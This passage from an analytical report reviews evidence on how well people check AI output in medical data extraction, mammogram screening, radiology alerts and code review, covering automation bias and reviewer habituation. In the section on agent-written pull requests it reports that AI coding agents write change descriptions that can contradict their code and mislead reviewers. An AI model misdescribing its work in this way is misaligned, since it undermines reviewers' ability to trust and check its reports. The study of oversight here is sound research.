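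Two smaller experiments timed people with and without access to an AI's extraction. In Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers each completed 360 extraction tasks on 90 trial publications. For half the tasks, they could see the output of LEADS, a small language model trained on medical literature. Their accuracy was 0.85 with LEADS and 0.80 without it, and the average time per task fell from 113.9 to 83.3 seconds. In a separate manual evaluation, LEADS alone got only 66% of study characteristics and 57% of trial results right, so the two researchers were probably correcting much of its output. They said its output needed verification but helped them find the relevant passage, whereas without it they spent much of their time reading the whole paper. The pilot had only two participants, so we can't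 infer from it how other people would use the tool.

*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized crossover trial in which five experienced reviewers summarised and assessed articles about mpox. They completed nine tasks with a summary from OpenAI's o3 model and 11 without one, averaging 27.5 minutes with the summary and 34.5 without it. After adjustment for the reviewer and the article, the estimated saving was 7.9 minutes. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.5 minutes to a saving of 17.3, so the trial does not establish that the AI saved any time.

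Ishikane and colleagues also report 100% accuracy in both conditions, based on nine summaries with the AI and 11 without it. If reviewers using the AI got 28% of summaries wrong, they would still get all nine right about one time in 20. The first author, who did not know which summaries had involved the AI, judged whether each conveyed the article's intended meaning. That is a much looser test than comparing over 100 items with an answer key. The model also received only the first 10,000 characters of each article, probably less than half of a typical one, and a summary can convey the general meaning while leaving out results from the rest.

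### The comparison that is still missing

These experiments compare people who have an AI's help with people who do not. They do not test whether a person who checks an AI's table catches as many errors as a person who extracts the data separately and then compares the two tables. Buscemi and colleagues asked the same question about pairs of humans.

Some researchers have tested AI tools as a replacement for one of the two human extractors. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025) used 30 articles that people had already double-extracted. Elicit, an AI research tool, found 92% of the data, and 92% of what it extracted was correct. For ChatGPT, the figures were 89% and 91%. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* likewise scored a model against the consensus of two people. These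 scores don't show how often the AI and a person are wrong on the same items.

A separate human extraction may add more here than in the Data Abstraction Assistant trial, because an AI may overlook different things from a person, and a person who has not seen the AI's table can't be swayed by it. But most of the time saving would disappear, and someone would have to resolve the disagreements. In the study by Gartlehner and colleagues, the AI-assisted and human-only tables differed on 23% of items, or about 34 per study. Some of those differences must have been harmless, since the two error rates add up to only 20%.

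In at least one systematic review, *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, two people extracted the data independently and finished before looking at Claude Sonnet 4.5's output. They chose this order to reduce the risk of copying invented data, but they did not compare it with checking the AI's table.

It is also unclear how much the human check contributes, because comparing AI-assisted work with human-only work does not show how the AI would have done alone. *meta-pipe* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents produce a whole systematic review and a person must approve the work at five points. It leaves open whether that oversight improves accuracy, and allows that people might make the result worse. An experiment could test both what checking adds and whether it catches as much as extracting the data again. Two groups would receive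 the same AI-extracted tables, one to check them and the other to extract the data themselves and compare. Both corrected sets would then be scored alongside the untouched tables. The answer key would have to come from neither method, and omissions would need a separate count.

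## What does double reading of mammograms show?

Many breast screening programmes have two people read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). Both readers have the same primary evidence, but the second can see the first one's decision in some places and not in others. Screening records therefore let researchers compare blinded second reads with those where the first verdict is visible. Later diagnoses also show which women had cancer, so nobody has to write an answer key, as somebody did for the data-extraction studies.

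Each reader, usually a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer, decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan or a biopsy. If the readers disagree, many programmes send the case to arbitration by a third reader or a small group. Some English centres also arbitrate cases in which both readers want a recall, to reduce unnecessary tests. If the readers miss a cancer, doctors may diagnose it between two screening rounds, as an interval cancer, or at the next round. Not all cancers found at these times are readers' mistakes, because some were too small to show on the earlier X-ray or did not yet exist.

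### What a second human reader adds

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 Dutch screening examinations in which the second reader did not know the first reader's decision. Either reader could have a woman recalled, without arbitration. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. The second readers raised more than six false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with fewer than four for each cancer the first readers found. The extra invasive cancers were also more often low-grade than those the first readers found (59% against 40%), and some of those low-grade cancers might never have harmed the patient.

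These figures allow a rough estimate of error correlation. Over two years, doctors diagnosed 162 interval cancers, and the programme found six more cancers because the person taking the X-rays raised a concern that neither radiologist had. The first readers therefore missed 250 of 866 cancers, or 29%. If the second readers had the same miss rate and their mistakes were independent, they would have caught about 178 of the 250. They caught 82, which implies a correlation of about 0.54. Part of that correlation must come from tumours that the X-rays did not show. Rereading the same images can't find those tumours, just as rereading the expenses folder can't reveal a correction that exists only in the hotel's books.

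### Hiding the first reader's decision

In England, the screening software can hide the first reader's decision from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records of 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. The second reader was blinded for 34% of the women. Among women attending their first screen, when the first reader had chosen recall, the second reader also chose it in 74.7% of cases if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they were blinded. When the first reader had decided against recall, second readers chose recall for 2.3% of women whether or not they were blinded.

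Copying a recall matters at centres that arbitrate only disagreements, because two matching decisions settle the case there. In the raw figures, second readers disagreed with 33.0% of first readers' recalls when they could see the first reader's decision and 38.6% when they could not. First readers recalled 39,407 women whose second reader could see that decision. If copying explains the whole difference, about 2,200 of these women missed a disagreement that would have led to arbitration. Treating a copied recall as independent confirmation is an example of correlation neglect.

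| Outcome in England | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled by the first reader | 5.09% | 5.35% |
| Women recalled by the second reader | 4.73% | 5.18% |
| Women recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |

With blinding, centres recalled about 20 fewer women per 10,000 and found about as many cancers. Sensitivity, counting interval cancers over three years, was 82.4% with blinding and 82.6% without.

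The first row of the table is a reason for caution, because first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded. Blinding the second reader can't directly affect the first reader, who decides before the second does. Of the 43 centres, 37 either almost always or almost never blinded the second reader, and those that blinded may have had more experienced readers or served different populations. First readers may also decide differently if they know that a colleague will see their answer.

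Cooper and colleagues adjusted for differences between centres and readers, and separately examined the six centres that used both arrangements. In those centres, the odds of recall after arbitration were still about 12% lower with blinding. That comparison removes some differences between centres, but readers could choose the setting, so blinded sessions may have differed in other ways.

The evidence that second readers copied recalls is stronger than the evidence that blinding improved screening. Second readers at the unblinded centres did not recall more women whom the first reader had passed. They should have done so if they were just more inclined to recall women in general.

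In the Netherlands, blinding seems to have increased the number of cancers found. Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015), as summarised by Cooper and colleagues, found a sensitivity of 83% with blinded second readers and 76% with unblinded ones. The share of women recalled without having cancer also rose, from 2.2% to 2.6%.

Second readers copying the first reader's recalls can't explain this difference. Without arbitration, the first reader's recall is enough, whether or not the second reader repeats it. For blinded reading to find more cancers, either the unblinded second readers were too willing to accept a decision *not* to recall, or something else differed between the two groups. The English data show no sign of this kind of deference. The two results may therefore reflect different habits in the two countries, and neither reliably predicts what would happen in a third.

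In a follow-up to the Dutch study, a third reader retrospectively settled the disagreements. With this simulated arbitration, sensitivity would have been 76% with blinding and 73% without. Arbitration would have removed most of the gain from blinding, because the third reader dismissed many of the cancers that only one reader had spotted.

A reader's deference may also depend on who made the first decision. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) analysed 83,265 examinations at a Scottish service where the first decision was hidden but second readers could choose to look at it. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves, and less often with less experienced ones. Pairs that agreed more sent fewer cases to arbitration, but did not find significantly more or fewer cancers. The service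 did not record whether a second reader had looked at the first decision. With only 11 readers and no data on interval cancers, the analysis could easily have missed a harmful effect.

### Reading after an AI

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in mammography, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) told 27 radiologists that the suggestions they saw came from a new AI product, though no AI was used. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists assigned each mammogram to a standard category of suspicion. Inexperienced readers chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

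The experiment shows that even experts can follow bad advice on images they are looking at themselves. But the size of the drop is weak evidence about ordinary screening. The 30% error rate is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, nobody's treatment depended on the answers, and a wrong category is not the same as a missed cancer.

An AI can also mislead a reader by leaving a cancer unmarked. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten readers from the UK's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included a high number of AI errors, but it tested the more dangerous kind of failure, in which no mark prompts the reader to look again.

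In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested a real product on mammograms from 220 women, with 95 cancers among them. Four radiologists acted as second readers. For each radiologist, the researchers randomly chose whether a case came with marks from the AI or from another radiologist, and whether to reveal the source. The second reader could accept, dismiss or add marks, and made the final decision.

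| Measure | AI reads first | Radiologist reads first |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the first reading | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| Sensitivity of the final decision | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Specificity of the first reading | 71.5% | 84.5% |
| Specificity of the final decision | 79.5% | 83.6% |
| Accuracy of the first reading | 74.0% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy of the final decision | 80.8% | 85.0% |

These figures come from the results section. The abstract reports the final decisions in the AI-first cases as the AI's own performance, which hides how much the second readers corrected.

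Sossavi and colleagues conclude that second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as a wrong one from a person. Strictly, the result is an odds ratio of 2.14 for reaching the correct final decision, after adjusting for whether the first reading was right. If second readers corrected 40% of human errors, for instance, that ratio would mean they corrected about 59% of AI errors. The final decisions were still less accurate when the AI read first, because it gave second readers many more false alarms.

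The readers' scepticism also led them to dismiss 13 correct marks on cancers, all made by the AI. In six of those cases they did not know that the first reader was an AI, so prejudice against machines is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The AI's frequent false marks may have made readers more likely to dismiss its correct ones.

Telling second readers whether an AI or a human had read first seems to have helped. They corrected a mistake in 19.1% of cases when they knew and 13.6% when they did not. In this experiment, then, experts who knew an AI's weaknesses did not simply defer to it. But 39% of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than 1% in ordinary screening, and the readers had no earlier mammograms to consult, so they might behave differently in routine work.

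### An AI as second reader, with people arbitrating

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested the whole workflow, including arbitration, in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. Using old mammograms of 45,602 women from two NHS centres in London, they compared two human readers with one human reader and an AI system. Both arrangements used the first reader's original decision, but in one the AI's decision replaced the second reader's. Twenty-two experienced readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases. Google made the AI system, and some of its staff took part in the study.

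After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two people, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%, respectively. The AI arrangement was noninferior, meaning the researchers could rule out that it was worse by more than five percentage points, the margin they had set in advance. Sensitivity looks low because the researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including cancers no one had noticed at the time.

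Replacing the second reader halved the number of ordinary readings, from 91,204 to 45,602, but increased arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time fell by 40%, assuming that one arbitration takes as long as five readings. The 40% figure may be too high, because applying the same assumption to their counts gives a saving of about 34%, or 31% if two people also read the mammograms that the AI could not process. The saving would disappear only if an arbitration took about 25 times as long as a reading.

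The AI also flagged many cancers that the original readers had missed, but most of these did not survive arbitration:

| When doctors found the cancer | Cancers | Flagged by first reader or AI | Recalled after arbitration | Flagged by either of two people | Recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 352 | 99.1% | 92.3% | 100% | 92.6% |
| Between screening rounds | 136 | 32.4% | 8.8% | 15.4% | 5.9% |
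| At the next round | 235 | 34.0% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 5.5% |

In 93 cases, the AI correctly recalled a woman with cancer and the arbitrators overruled it. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers and 52 turned up at the next round.

The arbitrators had to examine the primary evidence, the current mammograms and any earlier ones, before they saw the first reader's opinion and the AI's marks. But most of the 93 cancers were so faint that the original screening had missed them, and the AI did little to help arbitrators see them. It drew a box around a suspicious area without indicating its confidence or the type of abnormality. An arbitrator who saw normal tissue inside the box had no further reason to believe the AI.

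Sometimes there was nothing to see in the box because it was in the wrong place. Independent experts had recorded the location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those the AI had not marked the cancer. Its verdict was correct, but an arbitrator who checked the evidence it pointed to would have had good reason to reject that verdict.

Some of these correct recalls may have been luck. The AI marked something on the mammograms of 7% of women who remained free of cancer. At that rate, it would have marked about 26 of the 371 women with later cancers even if their mammograms showed no trace of cancer.

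In another 44 cases, the AI had marked the cancer correctly, although in 20 of these it had also marked other areas. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had marked one and missed another. The 93 overruled cases had an average of 1.27 false boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. The extra boxes may have distracted the arbitrators or lowered their trust in the AI.

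Earlier mammograms may also have misled the arbitrators. Three-quarters of the overruled cases had one, compared with half of all the AI cases that went to arbitration. The arbitrators knew that the AI did not use earlier images. They may have assumed that an area was harmless if it looked the same as it had three years before.

For the cancers that the original screening had missed, arbitration hardly separated the AI's correct recalls from its false ones. The AI flagged about 105 of these 371 cancers, and the arbitrators overruled 80 of those recalls (76%). They also overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 false recalls (74%). They did far better with cancers that human readers had originally found, overruling the AI on only 13. The arbitrators could confirm cancers that people can generally see, but when the AI may have detected something more, they could not tell from the same image whether to believe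 it.

However, accepting every AI recall would have added 2,307 false alarms for 93 women with cancer, or about 25 for each. If further tests had found only the 48 women in whom the AI is known to have marked a cancer, the ratio would have been about 48 to one. The second readers in the Dutch study by Coolen and colleagues raised between six and seven false alarms for each extra cancer. A programme could reasonably reject the AI's higher ratio, even though some of the women it did not recall would have benefited from an earlier diagnosis.

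These results also show that simulating arbitration can mislead. A companion study of the same AI, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), simulated replacing the second reader and predicted that 17.7% more cancers would be detected. With real arbitrators, Warren and colleagues found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 7.6 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two studies covered different sets of women, but a simulation depends on assumptions about how people will respond to the AI, and in London their response removed most of the AI's advantage.

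Arbitrators accept some cancers that only an AI has flagged. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a German study that added an AI to the usual two radiologists, who did not see its results until a consensus meeting. Among 15,356 women, the AI sent 861 extra cases to the meeting. The arbitrators recalled 149 more women, ten of whom had cancer. The AI missed 13 of the 115 cancers that the programme found, including four of an aggressive type, so it could not safely have worked alone. The study did not follow the women whose cases the arbitrators dismissed for long enough to learn how many had cancer, so it cannot show how many correct AI flags were overruled.

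### Using an AI score to decide how many people look

An AI can also determine how many radiologists read an examination without counting as a reader itself. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations had only one reader. The radiologists could also see the AI's findings as they read.

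*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading without AI. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. This difference was not statistically significant, but the result showed that the AI arrangement was not worse by more than the trial's 20% margin. Sánchez reports that the AI arrangement reduced the reading workload by 44%.

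This trial is the strongest evidence that a programme can drop the second human reading for most cases, because it was randomized and counted the cancers that surfaced afterwards. But a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that anyone could accept the AI's low scores without looking at the images. It also can't separate the effect of choosing which cases get two readers from the effect of showing radiologists the AI's marks.

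The benefit to patients is less certain than the rise in sensitivity suggests. Screening with the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, but there were only 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next round. Finding them early may save lives, but some may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

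Other trials give some support, though they tested different uses of AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, replacing one of two radiologists with an AI was noninferior for cancer detection. The review includes an average across that trial, MASAI and a Korean study of single reading, but cautions against using it. Replacing a reader, allocating readers and advising a single reader may have different effects.

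### Whether falling disagreement shows learning or complacency

Most of these studies recorded how people responded to an AI that was new to them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed the use of one AI over five years in a large hospital system. The AI looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs, on CT scans. When it detects one, it moves the scan up the queue and alerts the radiologist, highlighting the suspicious area. The radiologist has the full scan and makes the diagnosis.

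Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed in only 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

The fall could show that radiologists learned when to trust the AI, or that they stopped checking it. If 12 of every 100 positive findings were false, radiologists who rejected 30 were dismissing at least 18 real clots, and the fall was an improvement. If 30 of every 100 were false, radiologists who rejected 12 were accepting at least 18 clots that did not exist, and some patients may have received blood thinners they didn't need. The study compares the AI only with the radiologist who signed the report, so it can't show which case is closer to the truth.

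As a third explanation, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may fear legal liability if they overrule the AI and turn out to be wrong, and that hospitals may encourage agreement for the same reason. The AI's display also improved during the period, and new hospitals and radiologists joined, so the fall need not mean that individual radiologists changed their minds.

Radiologists varied widely around the average. Those most inclined to disagree rejected about 65% of positive findings in the first year, 30% in the second and about 50% by the fifth. This looks more like deference followed by renewed scepticism than steady learning, although the group may have included different radiologists each year.

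The AI's developer also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over an alert to inspect it. Radiologists who inspected about 8% of alerts accepted 81% of positive findings, as did those who inspected about 45%. Those who inspected 26% accepted 91%. Some who ignored the alerts may have examined the scan just as carefully without them. Radiologists with very different habits can have the same rate of agreement, so a hospital can't use that rate to tell who is checking.

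Follow-up scans provide a little evidence about who was right. Among patients whose radiologist had rejected a positive finding and who had another scan within 30 days, the AI and the radiologist both found a clot in 31% and both found none in 65%. These percentages are consistent with a group of only 26 patients. Doctors chose whom to scan again, and a clot can form or dissolve within a month, so the later scan doesn't reliably show who read the first one correctly.

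To tell learning from complacency, a hospital could have specialists reread a random sample of scans without seeing the AI's or the radiologist's verdict. It could track how often radiologists rejected the AI's false findings and how often they rejected its correct ones. Radiologists who were learning would reject fewer correct findings while still catching the false ones, whereas both rates would fall if they were becoming complacent. Software teams would need the same two rates to interpret a decline in their scrutiny of AI-written code.

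## What do code reviewers catch when an AI wrote or reviewed the code?

In most software teams, a programmer who wants to change a program must first have someone else look at the change, a practice called code review. The programmer submits a proposed change (a "pull request"), which shows the lines added and removed and a description of what the change does and why. Reviewers comment on particular lines, then approve the change or ask for corrections. Most teams also use automated tests, short programs that run the code and compare its results with the expected ones. After approval, someone merges the change into the main version of the program.

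Coding agents now write and describe code changes, and AI reviewers comment on changes made by people or other agents. An agent that submits a change is in effect giving a verdict that the change does what someone asked for.

Suppose the company in the expense example limits hotel spending to £150 a night and asks a coding agent to make its expenses software flag claims above the limit. The agent misunderstands the rule and compares the whole bill with £150, so the software wrongly flags a stay of three nights at £100 each. A reviewer could check the change in four ways:

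| Way of checking | What the reviewer does | Does it expose the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the description | Reads that the change flags hotel claims above the £150 limit | No, because a correct change could have the same description |
| Reading the change | Reads the line that compares the bill with 150 | Yes, if the reviewer knows the rule and notices that nothing divides the bill by the number of nights |
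| Running the code | Enters a few claims and looks at the results | Yes, if one of them is a cheap stay of several nights |
| Writing a separate solution | Programs the rule from the travel policy and compares both versions on last year's claims | Yes, if those claims include such a stay and the reviewer reads the policy correctly |

Reading the description of a code change is reviewing the verdict, and writing a separate solution is redoing the work. Reading or running the change itself falls between the two, because the reviewer uses the primary evidence but starts from the agent's solution.

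An AI agent's description of a pull request is a poor substitute for the code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) warns that agents write these descriptions without human oversight and may mislead reviewers on a large scale. A reviewer who reads only the description can't detect a mismatch with the code. In the experiments below, people read the code itself, so they were reviewing under fairly good conditions.

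### Starting from someone else's comments

When several people review a code change, later reviewers can usually see earlier comments. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether seeing them distorts the later reviewers' judgment. They gave each of 85 developers one of two changes to review. Both changes contained three bugs, two of one kind and one of another. About half the developers saw a comment, apparently from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two similar bugs. The comment might help them find the other similar bug, or distract them from the third.

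| Bug still to find | Found by developers who saw the comment | Found by developers who did not |
|---|---|---|
| First change, same kind as in the comment | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| First change, other kind | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second change, same kind as in the comment | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second change, other kind | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

In the first change, the comment pointed out that the code would crash if it received an empty value. Reviewers seldom look for this because they expect the code that supplies the value to check it, and the comment reminded them to look. In the second change, the comment was about a special case that the program handled wrongly. Reviewers look for such mistakes anyway, and the comment made no significant difference.

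Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing review comments remind developers to look for the kind of bug mentioned and don't make them miss other kinds, so teams have no reason to hide the comments. The evidence for the first claim is strong, but the evidence for the second is weaker. In both code changes, developers who saw a comment found the other kind of bug slightly less often (63% overall, against 71% for those who saw no comment). That difference could easily be chance, but an experiment of this size could also miss a real effect.

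In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 issues, from logic errors to misleading documentation, in 12 small programs, which 29 professional developers then reviewed. The developers reviewed some programs without help, some starting from a GPT-4 review, and some starting from a review that covered every planted issue. The researchers wrote this third kind of review themselves but presented it as the work of an AI.

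| Measure | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in a typical final review | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average number of issues reported, planted or not | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that developers commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

On average, the developers kept 89% of the points GPT-4 had raised, and they concentrated on the places it had flagged. Two outside developers rated GPT-4's additional points as less severe than the planted issues, but a trivial point can still be correct, so the 89% does not by itself show automation bias. GPT-4 also missed some serious bugs, such as a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16.

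More worryingly, the developers added little to GPT-4's reviews, which covered 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers working alone found half of the planted issues. If those given GPT-4's reviews had found half of the issues it missed, their final reviews would have covered about 71%. They covered 50%, no more than without the AI. The issues GPT-4 missed may have been harder for people too, which would explain part of the shortfall. But the developers also commented on fewer distinct lines, which suggests that they searched less widely.

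The AI review did not save time either. Developers who were given it took longer, even when it contained no mistakes, though the differences in the table are not statistically significant. They still had to read each comment and check it against the code.

The two experiments seem to disagree about whether an earlier review narrows a reviewer's attention, possibly because they tested different things. In 2020, each developer saw one short, correct comment before writing a review. In 2024, each received a draft review to edit and submit, and GPT-4's drafts averaged about nine points. A reviewer who sees a single comment can tell that most of the work remains, whereas a long draft can look nearly finished. The 2020 experiment also measured whether people found a second bug like the one in the comment, which is where a reminder should help most, while the 2024 experiment counted issues of many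 kinds. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the experiments also differed in their programs, their instructions and who had supposedly written the comments.

Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers write their own review before they see the AI's, as the EDPS also suggests. A team that works this way can't expect to save time.

### What newer AI reviewers change

Both experiments are dated, since the first involved no AI and the second used a model from 2023. Papers such as *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cite the 2024 result as a warning against trusting AI reviews too much, but AI reviewers now miss far less. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), they accepted 1.0% of buggy benchmark programs when asked for a verdict alone, and 0.8% when also asked to explain the bug and propose a fix.

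False alarms are now the larger problem. With the longer request, the AI reviewers rejected 16% of the correct programs in an audited set. If one program in ten had a bug, they would reject about 14 correct programs for every ten buggy ones they caught. A person who starts from such a review has little to gain by searching for missed bugs and is better off checking which alarms are real. The proposed fix helps with this, because a developer can run it against the tests. However, benchmark programs are usually short and come with a clear statement of the task, so AI reviewers may miss more bugs in a change to a large program.

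Programmers turn down most of the code changes that AI reviewers suggest. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents and 56.5% of those made by people. At least 85% of the conversations that an AI started ended after its first comment. These figures are compatible with the 89% in the 2024 experiment, because leaving a remark in a review takes much less conviction than changing the code. They suggest that programmers are selective when they have to work with the resulting code.

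AI agents seldom opened review conversations about agent-written code in these projects, and 94% of the ones they did open involved an agent reviewing its own work, which makes shared blind spots likely. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports that projects merged 45% of agent-written changes that only an AI had reviewed, compared with 68% of those that only people had reviewed. People may choose to review changes they already want, so human review may not explain the difference.

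*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people follow an AI more readily when it gives reasons. The researchers showed 34 people nine real code changes, each with a recommendation from GPT-4o to accept or reject it. Participants agreed with the recommendation 67% of the time when they saw it alone and 89% when they also saw the AI's review comments. When the researchers added explanations linked to particular lines, agreement was 77%, although participants said they trusted this version most. Only the difference between 67% and 89% was statistically significant.

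Every recommendation matched the project's decision, so by that standard the comments led people to more correct answers. But without any wrong recommendations, the experiment can't show whether the comments improved participants' judgment or just made them more likely to follow the AI. One participant who saw the full explanations accepted a change the project had rejected, because they thought the AI's argument contradicted its advice to reject it. A programming error also paired some changes with some conditions more often than others, so part of the difference between conditions may be due to how hard the changes were.

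### Knowing that an AI wrote the code

A reviewer who distrusts AI might read its code more carefully. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an AI tool. Some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw the same passage without it, so differences in the code could not explain the results.

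Participants looked longer at labelled passages. For one 25-line passage, the difference was about 15 seconds, or 60%. But their eye jumps across the code were the same length, and Khojah and colleagues treat shorter jumps as a sign of closer reading. They conclude that the label made people slower but not more thorough, although many participants said they had read the labelled code more carefully.

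That conclusion depends on the measure. Someone who pauses longer on each line may be thinking harder about it, even if the jumps between pauses stay the same. The researchers had planted bugs in the files but did not count how many each participant found, so we can't tell whether the extra time was useful.

The label also showed the instruction supposedly given to the AI, and 14 participants used it in their review. Some treated it as a requirement and went back and forth between it and the code. Comparing the two can reveal that an AI misread its instruction, but not that the instruction was wrong.

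Reviewers have more reason to be careful with security patches, which fix weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two patches for each of four real vulnerabilities. GPT-4o had written one patch and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other, and both passed the relevant tests. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one patch and an AI the other, then let them choose again.

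Apart from correctness, participants preferred patches that made clear how they removed the vulnerability, kept the program's existing functions and looked easy to install. Most ignored the information about who had written the patches, but some switched to the one supposedly written by a human, and a few admitted that this was their reason. Switching for that reason is the opposite of automation bias, but it isn't better checking, because these participants had learned nothing new about the code and had been given false information about its author. The preference for clear patches is also risky, because an AI can explain a faulty repair clearly.

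### Whether reviewers stop looking

In experiments, people know that someone is studying their reviews. Records from public software projects show how reviewers handle agent-written changes in their routine work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that people review agent-written changes less often than human-written ones, discuss them less and merge them several times faster.

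Part of such a gap can come from comparing different projects. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written changes. But within the same projects, people visibly took part in reviewing 30% of agent-written changes and 31% of human-written ones. The study also had to count changes as unreviewed when a person read and approved them without commenting.

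On agent-written changes, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. A team that counts every human comment as a sign of scrutiny will therefore overestimate how closely people examine agent-written code.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined whether reviewers habituate to agent-written changes, checking them less carefully after approving many. The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such changes over about seven months in 2025, and compared the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth.

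| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Yu and colleagues think habituation is a more likely reason than better code for the rise in approvals and the drop in comments. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust good code would have approved more of it but kept inspecting it as closely. The code may also have improved, since the main agents all received updates in 2025, and Yu and colleagues admit that they had no direct measure of code quality.

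However, the number of comments does not show how carefully reviewers read the code. A reviewer might leave no comments after reading every line of a flawless change, or after approving it unread. If the code improved, approvals would rise and comments would fall, just as they would if reviewers became habituated.

The other evidence has similar limits. Reviewers approved fewer human-written changes over the same period, so they had not become more lenient in general, but better agents would produce the same contrast. The agent-written changes did not get smaller, but changes can get better without getting smaller. Reviewers who worked with several agents became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts. The reviewers may have changed, but all three agents may also have improved, or people may have learned which tasks to give them.

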